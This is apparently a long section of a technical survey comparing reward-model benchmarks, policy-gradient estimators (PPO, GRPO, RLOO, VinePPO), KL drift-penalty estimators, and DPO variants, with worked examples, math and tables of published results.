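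They used 17 reward models to train policies with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard RLHF algorithm. Every run started from the same language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, which also generated the best-of-16 responses. Before PPO training, this model averaged 54.1 on the PPO evaluation tasks.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from the policy's model family, with similar training prompts | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
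| Three deliberately poor ones | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Three built on a different model, Llama 8B Instruct | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Two trained only on different prompts | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

The correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is 0.72 over all 17 reward models, but −0.72 without the three poor ones. Both figures reflect differences between the groups. Within the first group, benchmark scores span almost 19 points but PPO results span only 1.2, and the correlation is about −0.26. A low benchmark score is therefore a useful warning, but above about 50 the score is little help in predicting which reward model will train the better policy.

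The Llama-based reward models had the three highest best-of-16 scores but gave the worst PPO results outside the deliberately poor group. They could evidently pick good responses from the starting policy's output, but they may have scored its typical responses too similarly, or misjudged the responses the policy moved towards during training. Malik and colleagues didn't test these explanations against each other. They also reported the best checkpoint from each run, which hides any later decline.

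Other studies also found that benchmark accuracy is a weak predictor of reinforcement learning results. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation between scores on the original RewardBench and RLHF results among top reward models. *R-Align* (2026) compared two language-model judges with similar benchmark scores. A policy trained with one kept improving, while a policy trained with the other collapsed even though its reward kept rising. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a reward model's vulnerability to reward hacking mattered more than its RewardBench score. Training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised chat scores mainly by making answers longer, while training with a 72-billion-parameter one kept answer length much more stable.

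Shang and colleagues trained four language models with each of 13 reward models. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, even though they measured accuracy on the training prompts. They then tried a version of accuracy that ignores a ranking mistake if the rejected responses score below the policy's average, since training will push those responses down anyway. This version usually predicted the gain better, but its correlation did not exceed 0.4 either. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports a higher correlation than other benchmarks for both best-of-N and PPO, in the narrower setting of individual users' preferences.

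### Loss comparisons that report only accuracy

Researchers rely on accuracy partly because measuring it takes less time and compute than training a policy. Malik and colleagues needed about 8 minutes to score an 8-billion-parameter reward model on their benchmark, but each PPO run took two days on 16 GPUs.

Skywork-Reward compared eight losses only on benchmark accuracy, so its results are better evidence about best-of-N than about reinforcement learning. The gaps between the top losses are far too small to predict which would train the best policy, but the pointwise loss's poor result on chat is a more serious concern.

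A reward model's loss function can also change the trained policy without changing the model's accuracy. Label smoothing and margin squared error keep the responses in the same order but shrink large score gaps, which lowers reward variance. With a fixed learning rate and no normalisation, the policy would then learn more slowly, but accuracy on a benchmark of ranked pairs would be the same. Even tests without reinforcement learning can give conflicting results, as best-of-8 and ProcessBench did for step labels.

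Researchers comparing losses for use in reinforcement learning should therefore train a policy with each loss from the same starting point and track true quality throughout the run. If that takes too much compute, they can instead measure accuracy and reward variance on the policy's own responses. This can reveal a reward model that suits the starting policy badly, but not errors on responses that the policy will only produce later.

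## Biased and unbiased gradient estimates in reinforcement learning

Developers have to turn even a good reward into changes to the policy. Computing the exact direction of improvement would mean summing over every response the policy could give, so developers estimate it from a small sample of responses. Unbiased estimates exist, but widely used algorithms introduce bias to reduce variance or computation.

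### The policy gradient and its baseline

For one prompt, the expected reward is $J=\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)\,r(y)$. Since $\nabla\pi_\theta=\pi_\theta\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, its gradient is

$$\nabla J=\sum_y r(y)\,\nabla\pi_\theta(y)=E\big[r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\big].$$

Averaging $r\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ over sampled responses therefore gives an unbiased estimate. This is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. Subtracting a constant $b$, the baseline, from every reward leaves the average unchanged, because

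$$E[b\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta]=b\,\nabla\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)=b\,\nabla 1=0.$$

Suppose a policy answers correctly with probability $p=\sigma(\theta)$. Then $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ is $1-p$ for a correct answer and $-p$ for a wrong one. If $p=0.5$ and the rewards are 11 and 10, a single response gives an estimate of 5.5 or −5. The estimates average to the true gradient, 0.25, but their standard deviation is 5.25. Subtracting a baseline of 10.5 from the reward makes the estimate exactly 0.25 for both outcomes.

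A badly chosen baseline can add variance. When the correct answer has probability $p=0.9$ and the rewards are 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, the standard deviation of the gradient estimate is 0.03 without a baseline and 0.24 with the average reward, 0.9, as the baseline. The log-probability gradient is nine times as large for the rare wrong answer as for the correct one, so the best baseline is close to the wrong answer's reward. In a language model, the size of this gradient probably depends much less on whether the answer is right, which makes the average reward a reasonable choice.

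The proof also requires that the baseline not depend on the response whose reward it adjusts. GRPO breaks this rule, because the group's mean includes each response's own reward. The damage is slight, since

$$r_i-\bar r=\frac{G-1}{G}\Big(r_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i}r_j\Big).$$

With eight responses, the average update shrinks by an eighth but keeps its direction. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) avoids this shrinkage by using the mean reward of the other responses as each response's baseline. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) classifies GRPO's gradient as a U-statistic, an estimate that averages a function over all small subsets of a sample, in this case pairs of responses.

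### Value networks and group averages

PPO treats each token as a separate action. It trains a second network, the value network, to predict the final reward from the prompt and the text so far, $s_t$. With $\hat V$ for the prediction and no discounting, the advantage of a token is

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge0}\lambda^l\,\big[r_{t+l}+\hat V(s_{t+l+1})-\hat V(s_{t+l})\big].$$

At $\lambda=1$, the intermediate value predictions cancel, and the advantage is the total remaining reward minus $\hat V(s_t)$. The value network is then only a baseline, so its errors cause no bias. At $\lambda=0$, a token's advantage is the change in predicted value after that token, plus any immediate reward. This removes the randomness of later tokens and rewards, but the network's errors bias the update. If the prediction wrongly drops from 0.8 to 0.3 after a harmless token, training will discourage that token every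 time.

A group average estimates only the value of the prompt, so every token in a response gets the same advantage. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this baseline "prompt-local" because it compares a response only with others to the same prompt. It requires sampling extra responses but avoids the need for a value network, which is usually about as large as the policy.

In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) tested whether PPO's variance reduction was worth its bias in RLHF. They trained models with about 7 billion parameters to summarise posts and hold conversations. In the cleanest test, they changed only $\lambda$, and the reward fell steadily as they lowered it from 1, the unbiased setting, to 0.95, 0.5 and 0. The next table gives win rates against reference responses, as judged by GPT-4.

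| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Value network as a baseline only | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| Running average as baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, two responses per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO, four responses per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

Ahmadian and colleagues argue that a pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few plausible tokens, so gradients vary much less than in training from scratch. The evidence that PPO does worse is more convincing than the size of the gap. The Llama model trained with PPO gave answers averaging 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO with four responses, which suggests that something besides bias went wrong in that run.

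Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, examined the value network on mathematics problems, estimating the true value of each partial solution from 256 sampled completions. The network was well trained by the usual measure, explaining 70% to 90% of the variance in outcomes, but for most of training it picked the best of five possible next steps hardly more often than chance. This is probably because a network can explain most of the variance by predicting which problems are hard, like the verifier that detects only difficulty, while assigning credit requires comparing steps within one problem.

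Their replacement uses the same estimate as soft step labels, the success rate of $K$ completions, but the policy itself writes the completions. It credits each step with the change in that rate, which gives an unbiased gradient for any $K$. With $K=9$, the estimates were within 0.05 of the true value 70% to 90% of the time, compared with at most 65% for the value network. Most of these accurate estimates must come from steps where the outcome is nearly settled. If the true value is 0.5, for example, the closest possible estimates are 4/9 and 5/9, both off by more than 0.05.

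VinePPO had the highest test accuracy of the methods compared, including PPO, GRPO and RLOO, for both models and both datasets. Each iteration took up to twice as long as PPO's for the 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long for the 1.1-billion-parameter one. VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of the time for the larger model and one third for the smaller. It might not be faster than PPO for reasoning traces of many thousands of tokens, because generating nine completions from every step would take a lot of compute.

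These results qualify the claim that variance hardly matters in fine-tuning. Apart from details such as clipping, RLOO and VinePPO estimate the same gradient on average, so VinePPO's lead most likely comes from its lower variance. Raising $K$ from 1 to 3 and then 9, which affects only the variance, also improved accuracy. In both studies, the bias from a bootstrapped value network outweighed the benefit of reduced variance.

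Later evidence is less one-sided. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter model earned similar rewards on an arithmetic puzzle after 250 steps with PPO (0.567) and GRPO (0.575). According to *AMIR-GRPO* (2026), the 2025 method VAPO returned to a value network and adapted $\lambda$ to response length. Length matters because at $\lambda=0.95$ a reward 100 tokens away gets a weight of only 0.6%, so the training signal for early tokens comes almost entirely from the value network's predictions.

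### Importance weights for data from an older policy

The policy gradient formula assumes that the responses come from the current policy. In practice, developers often reuse a batch for several updates, or generate new responses while training continues. If an older policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ wrote the response, an importance weight corrects for the difference:

$$\nabla J=E_{\text{old}}\big[w\,r\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\big],\qquad w=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid s_t)}.$$

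Weighting each response by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the older one gives an unbiased gradient estimate if the older policy could have produced every response that the current one can. But the weight is a product over tokens, so small changes compound. If the current policy makes each of 200 tokens 5% more likely, the weight is $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000, while making each 5% less likely gives a weight of about 0.000035.

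Real per-token ratios fall on both sides of 1 and partly cancel when multiplied, but this helps only for short responses. Suppose the logarithms of the ratios are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the weights average 1. The weight for a response of $T$ tokens then has a variance of $e^{0.0025T}-1$, which is 0.65 for 200 tokens and 147 for 2,000. At 2,000 tokens, a thousand old responses would be about as informative as seven fresh ones.

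Truncating the weights limits this variance but adds bias. Suppose a response had a probability of 0.01 under the old policy and has 0.10 under the new one, so its weight is 10. If we estimate its new probability using samples from the old policy, capping the weight at 2 lowers the expected estimate from 0.10 to 0.02, a downward bias of 0.08. The cap also reduces the variance per sample from 0.99 to 0.04. The capped estimate has the smaller mean squared error up to about 150 samples, by the earlier crossing formula.

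PPO and GRPO go further and weight each token by its own ratio $\rho_t$, ignoring the ratios of the other tokens. They also clip it, by maximising

$$\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big).$$

With $\epsilon=0.2$, a token stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by 20% if its advantage is positive, or fallen by 20% if its advantage is negative. The resulting gradient is biased, but a long product of probability ratios cannot make it explode.

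Clipping matters little when the policy changes slowly. Ahmadian and colleagues found that it affected less than 5% of the loss on average and that removing it did no harm. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, studied it in Qwen3 reasoning models. In base models, which had no training after pretraining, the clipping rate was only about 0.3%, and raising the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 had little effect or did slight harm. In models trained further, the higher limit improved accuracy. The limit of 1.2 had often clipped words such as "therefore" and "but", which tend to open a new line of reasoning.

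### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

GRPO's other departure from the policy gradient is to divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For a prompt that the policy solves with probability $p$, subtracting the mean gives an average update proportional to $\nabla p$. In a large group the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so dividing by it gives

$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt p\big).$$

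GRPO with yes-or-no rewards therefore tends to maximise the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ over prompts, not average accuracy. The weight on a prompt is 2 at $p=0.5$, 3.3 at 0.1 or 0.9, and 10 at 0.01 or 0.99. "Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training" calls this a difficulty bias, and its variant, Dr. GRPO, drops the division by the standard deviation of the rewards. The extra weight is easier to defend for very hard prompts than for those the policy almost always solves, where one unlucky mistake causes a large update.

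Liu and colleagues tested this with training sets of 5,000 easy, medium or hard mathematics problems, sampling eight responses per prompt. On easy problems, the responses soon became nearly all correct, the standard deviation of the rewards shrank, and training became unstable. Removing the division by the standard deviation fixed this. On hard problems, the rewards kept varying and the division made little difference.

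They then subtracted the group's mean but divided by the standard deviation of the whole batch. Suppose a batch has two prompts, with seven of eight answers correct on one and four of eight on the other. Under GRPO, the one wrong answer to the first prompt gets an advantage of −2.65, and answers to the second get 1 or −1. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation instead gives −1.89 and ±1.08, which have the same ratio as the undivided values. The mixed version therefore removes the bias across prompts and changes only the overall step size.

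It did better than GRPO's normalisation on base models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues attribute this to smaller, steadier updates, so a lower learning rate might have given GRPO some of the same benefit. The evidence is training curves for one model family.

Response length causes a similar bias. GRPO averages the loss over the tokens in each response before averaging over responses, so each token in a wrong answer of 4,000 tokens gets a quarter of the penalty it would get in one of 1,000. Averaging over the tokens of all responses at once is closer to the true policy gradient. Liu and colleagues found that this token-level average helped base models, but that for models with further training, the biased average did better on most datasets. They suggest that those models already reason stably and gain nothing from weighting every token equally.

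For base models, they combined the mixed normalisation with token-level averaging, using PPO's loss and no value network. This beat both GRPO and DAPO, a more elaborate algorithm that filters prompts and penalises overlong answers, among other changes. The winning method is both the simplest of the three and the closest to an unbiased gradient, so someone choosing by either simplicity or theory would have picked it.

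### Removing and adding components

In *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?*, Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026) tested GRPO with different parts removed. They trained three small models on 1,800 grade-school problems, updating about 10% as many parameters as each model contains. One variant dropped the probability ratios and clipping, another ignored responses with negative advantages, and a third used raw rewards without a baseline or normalisation. The table gives average accuracy on five English mathematics benchmarks, with Llama's starting score recalculated from its five results.

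| Objective | Qwen2.5, 0.5B | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | Llama 3.2, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.8 | 32.8 | 17.2 |
| GRPO | 25.6 | 37.3 | 20.1 |
| No ratios or clipping | 26.5 | 38.3 | 20.2 |
| Positive advantages only | 17.0 | 35.7 | 19.8 |
| Raw rewards | 22.6 | 30.9 | 19.0 |

Across all nine benchmarks and three models, the version without ratios or clipping beat GRPO in 17 comparisons, lost in 9 and tied in one. Even if the comparisons were independent, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 17% of the time. The experiment supports the claim that leaving out clipping is harmless, but not that it improves results. If each batch were used for only one update, every ratio would equal 1 and the two losses would have identical gradients.

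One of the other two variants trained only on positive advantages, which biases the gradient, and the smallest model collapsed within 20 steps into extremely short answers. The other used raw rewards, which avoids this bias because a baseline doesn't change the average gradient, yet it also did worse than GRPO for every model. Higher variance seems the most likely cause, though removing the normalisation also changed the step size. Carrino and colleagues agree with Ahmadian and colleagues about clipping, but also show that even a pretrained model needs a good baseline.

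In *JustRL*, He, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with GRPO for 4,380 steps, keeping every setting fixed. They used a simple rule-based verifier and no drift penalty, and the only technique they added was a higher clipping limit. The model averaged 54.9% on nine mathematics benchmarks, against 53.1% for ProRL-V2, which used nine training stages and several more techniques. With the same settings, a second model reached 64.3%, against 63.8% for a method that gives the model partial solutions as hints.

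He and colleagues estimate that they used about half as much computation as ProRL-V2. They assume that ProRL-V2 discarded half its sampled prompts as too easy or too hard; without that assumption, the two used roughly the same amount. The comparison shows that a simple recipe can be competitive, but it doesn't show which omission helped, because the recipes also differed in training data.

Their ablations are better controlled. On AIME 2024, a competition test, the plain recipe reached 55%. Penalizing answers close to the length limit lowered this to 50%, and adding a more forgiving verifier lowered it further to 45%. The randomness of the policy's choices also fell by about half, which suggests the model settled on short answers before it explored enough alternatives.

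The verifier result is surprising because the new verifier was meant to reject fewer correct answers, and a similar change had raised accuracy in *TinyV*. He and colleagues suggest that strict formatting rules may force the model to be more precise. But they didn't test the new verifier without the length penalty, so the verifier and the penalty may just work badly together.

### Unbiased gradients for the drift penalty

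The clearest win for the theoretically correct estimator concerns the penalty for drifting from a reference policy, usually the starting model. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, consider the objective

$$E[r(y)]-\beta\,D_{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Nobody can compute the divergence over all possible texts, so training estimates it from the sampled tokens. With $u=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)/\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)$, the two common estimators are

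$$k_1=-\log u,\qquad k_3=u-1-\log u.$$

Both estimators of the divergence are unbiased because $u$ averages 1 under the current policy. Suppose the policy chooses heads with probability 0.6 and the reference policy with 0.5. The divergence is 0.020, and both estimators average 0.020. But $k_1$ is 0.18 for heads and −0.22 for tails, while $k_3$ is 0.016 for heads and 0.027 for tails. The standard deviation of $k_3$ is about 36 times smaller, which is why many developers prefer it.

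An unbiased estimate of the penalty doesn't guarantee an unbiased gradient. The policy affects the penalty both through the formula and through which tokens it samples, so the gradient has two terms:

$$\nabla E[k]=E[\nabla k]+E[k\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta].$$

Adding $k$ to the loss and differentiating gives only the first term of the gradient, while subtracting $k$ from the reward gives only the second. For $k_1$, the first term is $E[\nabla\log\pi_\theta]=0$, so subtracting $k_1$ from the reward gives the whole gradient. For $k_3$, both terms contribute, so either placement alone gives a biased gradient estimate.

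The table gives the average gradient in the coin example, with $\pi_\theta(\text{heads})=\sigma(\theta)$, and what happened when Shah and colleagues trained language models.

| Placement | Average gradient (true value 0.097) | Training |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward | 0.097 | Stable |
| $k_1$ in the loss | 0 | Often unstable |
| $k_3$ in the reward | −0.003 | Partial or complete collapse |
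| $k_3$ in the loss, as in GRPO | 0.100 | Stable |
| $k_3$ in both | 0.097 | Stable |

With $k_1$ in the loss, the penalty has no effect on average and only adds noise. With $k_3$ in the reward, the gradient has the wrong sign, so the penalty pushes the policy slightly further from the reference. With two outcomes, the sign is wrong whenever the policy is more certain than the reference, and reinforcement learning tends to make policies more certain.

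GRPO's placement avoids collapse because it follows the gradient of a sensible penalty at each token, the divergence in the opposite direction, $D_{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$. The two divergences have nearly the same gradient when the policies are close. GRPO's penalty gradient also leaves out each token's effect on the divergence at later tokens.

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics, using RLOO and fresh responses for every update. They tested the models on two mathematics benchmarks and on college physics, chemistry and biology. At $\beta=0.05$, putting $k_1$ in the reward beat GRPO's placement on every test. The average relative gain was 6% in mathematics and 19% in the sciences for Qwen, and 16% and 4% for Llama. In a shorter run with Qwen, putting $k_3$ in both places also beat putting it only in the loss. That comparison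 isolates the effect of the missing term because both setups use the same estimator.

The unbiased gradient had favourable conditions here. Its proof requires only the probabilities that the two policies assign to the sampled tokens, which are already computed, and responses from the current policy, which the experiment supplied. It doesn't depend on a model of human choice, which could be wrong, or on an estimated error rate. The correction also doesn't have to add much variance. In the coin example, the gradient from $k_1$ in the reward has a standard deviation of 0.030, compared with 0.041 for GRPO's placement.

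Importance weighting also relies on known probabilities, but its variance can make it unusable. Shah and colleagues had this problem when they trained on responses from older policies. An exact correction would have required the product of token ratios, so they used approximations, and every placement was biased. Training remained stable with the same two placements, and $k_1$ in the reward still gave better final results than $k_3$ in the loss.

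Bias may not explain the whole gap, because the same $\beta$ produces penalties of different strength under the two placements. If the policy in the coin example chooses heads 95% of the time, the intended gradient is 0.14 and GRPO's is 0.45. Smaller values of $\beta$ gave better results under both placements, so GRPO's version may have lost partly because it restrained confident policies too much. The Qwen policies trained with it stayed closer to the reference by one measure and remained more random, although Shah and colleagues say these measurements don't directly explain the difference. Tuning $\beta$ separately for each placement would be a fairer test.

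A correct gradient also doesn't guarantee that the penalty helps. When Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict the inputs and outputs of computer programs, they got the best results with no drift penalty.

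## Training directly on preferences without a reward model

DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the language model on a fixed set of preference pairs. If its assumptions hold, it reaches the same policy as fitting a reward model and then running reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the original model. Later methods changed the loss, either to repair the theory or in ways that abandon part of it.

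### From the drift penalty to the DPO loss

For one prompt, RLHF looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$E_\pi[r(y)]-\beta D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model. Define a new policy $\pi^*(y)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$, where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The objective then equals $\beta\log Z-\beta D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The divergence is zero when $\pi=\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. Solving its definition for the reward gives

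$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z.$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the unknown $Z$ cancels. Putting the model being trained, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$ gives the DPO loss for a pair:

$$-\log\sigma(\beta h),\qquad h=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r)}.$$

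Here $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. The margin $h$ measures how far training has shifted the odds between them. If annotators prefer $y_c$ 73% of the time and $\beta=0.1$, the loss is lowest at $h=10$, which means multiplying the odds by about 22,000. In a 200-token response, making each token 5% more likely is enough to do this.

The loss depends only on the margin $h$, so it can fall while both responses become less likely. If the chosen response's probability halves and the rejected one's drops to a quarter of its original value, $h$ still rises by 0.69. The lost probability goes to responses outside the comparison data.

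### IPO and near-certain preferences

When annotators always prefer the same response in a pair, the logistic loss has no minimum, so the margin grows without limit and $\beta$ no longer keeps the policy near its starting point. Preference datasets usually have one label per pair, so every recorded preference looks certain. In practice, developers stop training before the margins become enormous.

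Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimization (IPO) in response. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) describes it as a way to drop the Bradley-Terry assumption. IPO replaces the logistic loss with a squared one:

$$\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2.$$

If a fraction $q$ of annotators prefer the first response, the squared loss is lowest at $h=(2q-1)/(2\beta)$. The table compares the two targets at $\beta=0.1$.

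| Share preferring the first response | DPO margin | IPO margin |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 10 | 2.3 |
| 95% | 29 | 4.5 |
| 99% | 46 | 4.9 |
| 100% | No limit | 5 |

When all pairs of responses are equally common and the policy can take any form, IPO gives the policy that would be optimal if each response's reward were its average win rate. A win rate can't exceed 1, so the drift penalty still limits how far the policy moves. But the average win rate is also the Borda count, so IPO's result depends on which other responses are in the dataset.

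Because IPO's target margin is fixed, a policy can reach zero loss and still favour the rejected response. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that this happens when the starting model favours the rejected response by more than the target margin. For example, if the starting model gives the rejected response a log-probability 20 higher than the chosen one's, perfect training at $\beta=0.1$ only narrows the gap to 15. Gaps of that size are common between responses of different lengths, since every extra token lowers the total log-probability.

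### SimPO and average log-probability

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, objected that DPO trains one quantity while text generation depends on another. DPO compares a response's probability with its probability under the reference model, but generation uses only the trained model. After DPO training, only about half of the training pairs had a higher average log-probability per token for the chosen response. Their loss therefore uses that average directly:

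$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log\pi_\theta(y_c)-\frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log\pi_\theta(y_r)-\gamma\right),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens and $\gamma$ is a margin that the chosen response should win by.

SimPO keeps the logistic function but not the derivation from the RLHF objective. Leaving out the reference model could be read as using a reference that treats all texts as equally likely, but dividing by length has no counterpart in that objective. The loss also doesn't penalise drifting from the starting policy. Meng and colleagues rely on a low learning rate and varied training data to limit drift, and found that the trained policy stayed fairly close to the starting one.

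In experiments by Meng and colleagues, SimPO beat DPO and IPO, both of which have better theoretical grounding. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that they had first trained on example conversations, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 21.5% for SimPO, 15.1% for DPO and 11.8% for IPO. With Mistral's own instruction-tuned model, the figures were 32.1%, 26.8% and 20.3%. Meng and colleagues considered tuning crucial for all the methods, including DPO, and advised setting SimPO's $\beta$ between 2.0 and 2.5.

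### Rewards that the policy can't express

The DPO derivation also assumes that the policy can be any probability distribution over responses. A real model has a limited number of parameters, and changing them to adjust the probability of one response also changes the probabilities of others. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) works out what DPO learns when the policy is limited in this way.

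Each policy implies a reward, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so a restricted set of policies implies a restricted set of rewards. If the true reward lies outside that set, then even unlimited Bradley-Terry data lead DPO to the policy that minimises

$$\sum_{a,a'} n_{a,a'}\,D_{KL}\big(p^*_{a,a'}\,\|\,p^\theta_{a,a'}\big).$$

Here $p^*_{a,a'}$ is the true probability of preferring response $a$ to $a'$, $p^\theta_{a,a'}$ is the probability implied by the policy, and the weight $n_{a,a'}$ is the number of comparisons between the two responses in the data. This is White's result for maximum likelihood under a wrong model. No available policy fits every pair, so the errors that remain after DPO training depend mostly on the pairs compared most often.

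Their example has three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives them probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so it can make A more likely only by making B less likely. It starts at $\theta=0$, where all three are equally likely. The table shows the result for $\beta=2$.

| Pairs in the data | $\theta$ | Probability of B | Average true reward |
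|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 0 | 33% | 1.00 |
| A and C only | 0.50 | 19% | 0.88 |
| A and B only | −0.25 | 42% | 1.09 |
| B and C only | −1.00 | 67% | 1.42 |
| All three equally | −0.21 | 41% | 1.08 |
| RLHF with the true reward | −0.33 | 45% | 1.13 |

When the data mostly compare A with C, DPO correctly learns that A is better than C. But raising A's probability makes B, the best response, less likely, and the policy ends up worse than it started. Comparing only B with C gives the highest reward, but the policy moves three times as far from the starting policy as the RLHF solution does. After subtracting the drift penalty, it scores 0.89, also below the starting policy's 1.00. RLHF avoids both errors here because its reward model can represent all three rewards before the policy has to make trade-offs, though a real reward model could be misspecified too.

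Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, also argue that the choice of pairs determines whether DPO helps. They calculate that the first training step on a pair improves expected quality in proportion to the quality gap between its two responses. They assume that the gradients of the two responses are unrelated and equally large, and they leave out the effect on all other responses. In the example above, A is a full point better than C, but training on that pair lowers average quality because it also makes B less likely.

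Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds a trainable correction $\delta$ to the implied reward of every response in the dataset. A penalty discourages corrections that would change which policy RLHF prefers, so in the example A and B must get the same correction. The implied rewards can then match the true ones exactly with $\beta\theta=-0.5$ and a correction of 1.5 for A and B. This gives $\theta=-0.25$ however often each pair appears, provided the data link all three responses. The result differs from the RLHF value of −0.33 because AuxDPO relies on an approximation that becomes exact as $\beta$ grows.

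Llama-3.1-8B scored 25.4% on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions from many subjects, before preference training. After training on UltraFeedback, it scored 27.1% with DPO, 31.7% with IPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. When trained on MMLU-Pro questions instead, it scored 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO.

It is less clear that AuxDPO wins by correcting misspecification. A language model has far more parameters than its preference dataset has responses. If the gradients for those responses are linearly independent, the only corrections that fully satisfy the condition are zero, and AuxDPO becomes plain DPO. But the method only penalizes violations of the condition, so the corrections can still be nonzero and may work partly as slack for pairs that are mislabelled or hard to fit. The 14-point gain from UltraFeedback also seems too large to reflect new knowledge of chemistry or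 law, so some of it may come from answering in the expected format.

### Twenty variants and one set of parameters

In Li's comparison of 20 DPO variants, none significantly beat plain DPO, and SimPO did 11.5 points worse. Li reports using each method's published default settings, but the configuration lists $\beta=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.5$ for SimPO. That $\beta$ is a twentieth of the lowest value that Meng and colleagues recommend. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (2024), a tuning study, recommends a $\beta$ of 1.0 or 1.5.

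The difference matters because $\beta$ multiplies a total over all tokens in DPO but an average per token in SimPO. For SimPO to reach a margin of 0.5 at $\beta=0.1$, the chosen response's tokens would have to be about 150 times as likely, on average, as the rejected one's. At $\beta=2$, they need to be only 28% more likely. In Li's runs, SimPO therefore kept widening the gap between chosen and rejected responses long after the training signal would have weakened at the recommended setting. The 11.5-point deficit is good evidence against using SimPO with DPO's $\beta$ but only weak evidence against the method in general.

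Other results show how much these settings can matter. In *ξ-DPO*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with SimPO on pairs of similar quality. Lowering $\gamma$ from 6 to 1 raised its win rate from 3.2% to 49.5%. They also reproduce an earlier result for DPO, in which raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the win rate from 43% to 33% on pairs of similar quality but raised it from 7% to 31% on pairs that differed widely. No single value of $\beta$ would therefore give DPO a fair test on both datasets. *Pre-DPO* (2025) handles the problem by searching values from 0.005 to 1.0 for DPO and, separately, from 2.0 to 2.5 for SimPO.

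### What five seeds can detect

Li's corrected threshold of 0.0026 is hard to reach with five seeds. If repeated runs of each variant have a standard deviation of 2 points, which is typical of the reported results, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of 1.26 points. The test requires a difference of 4.3 standard errors, or about 5.4 points, which is more than the 4.1-point lead of the top variant, ORPO.

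A variant that was truly 4 points better than DPO would pass this test only about a quarter of the time. Li states that the design has an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference, but under these assumptions the chance is about 1%, and reaching 80% would require a true gap of nearly 7 points. Detecting a two-point improvement 80% of the time would take around 32 runs per variant. The study can therefore rule out large gains over DPO, but not the gains of a few points that papers on new losses often report.

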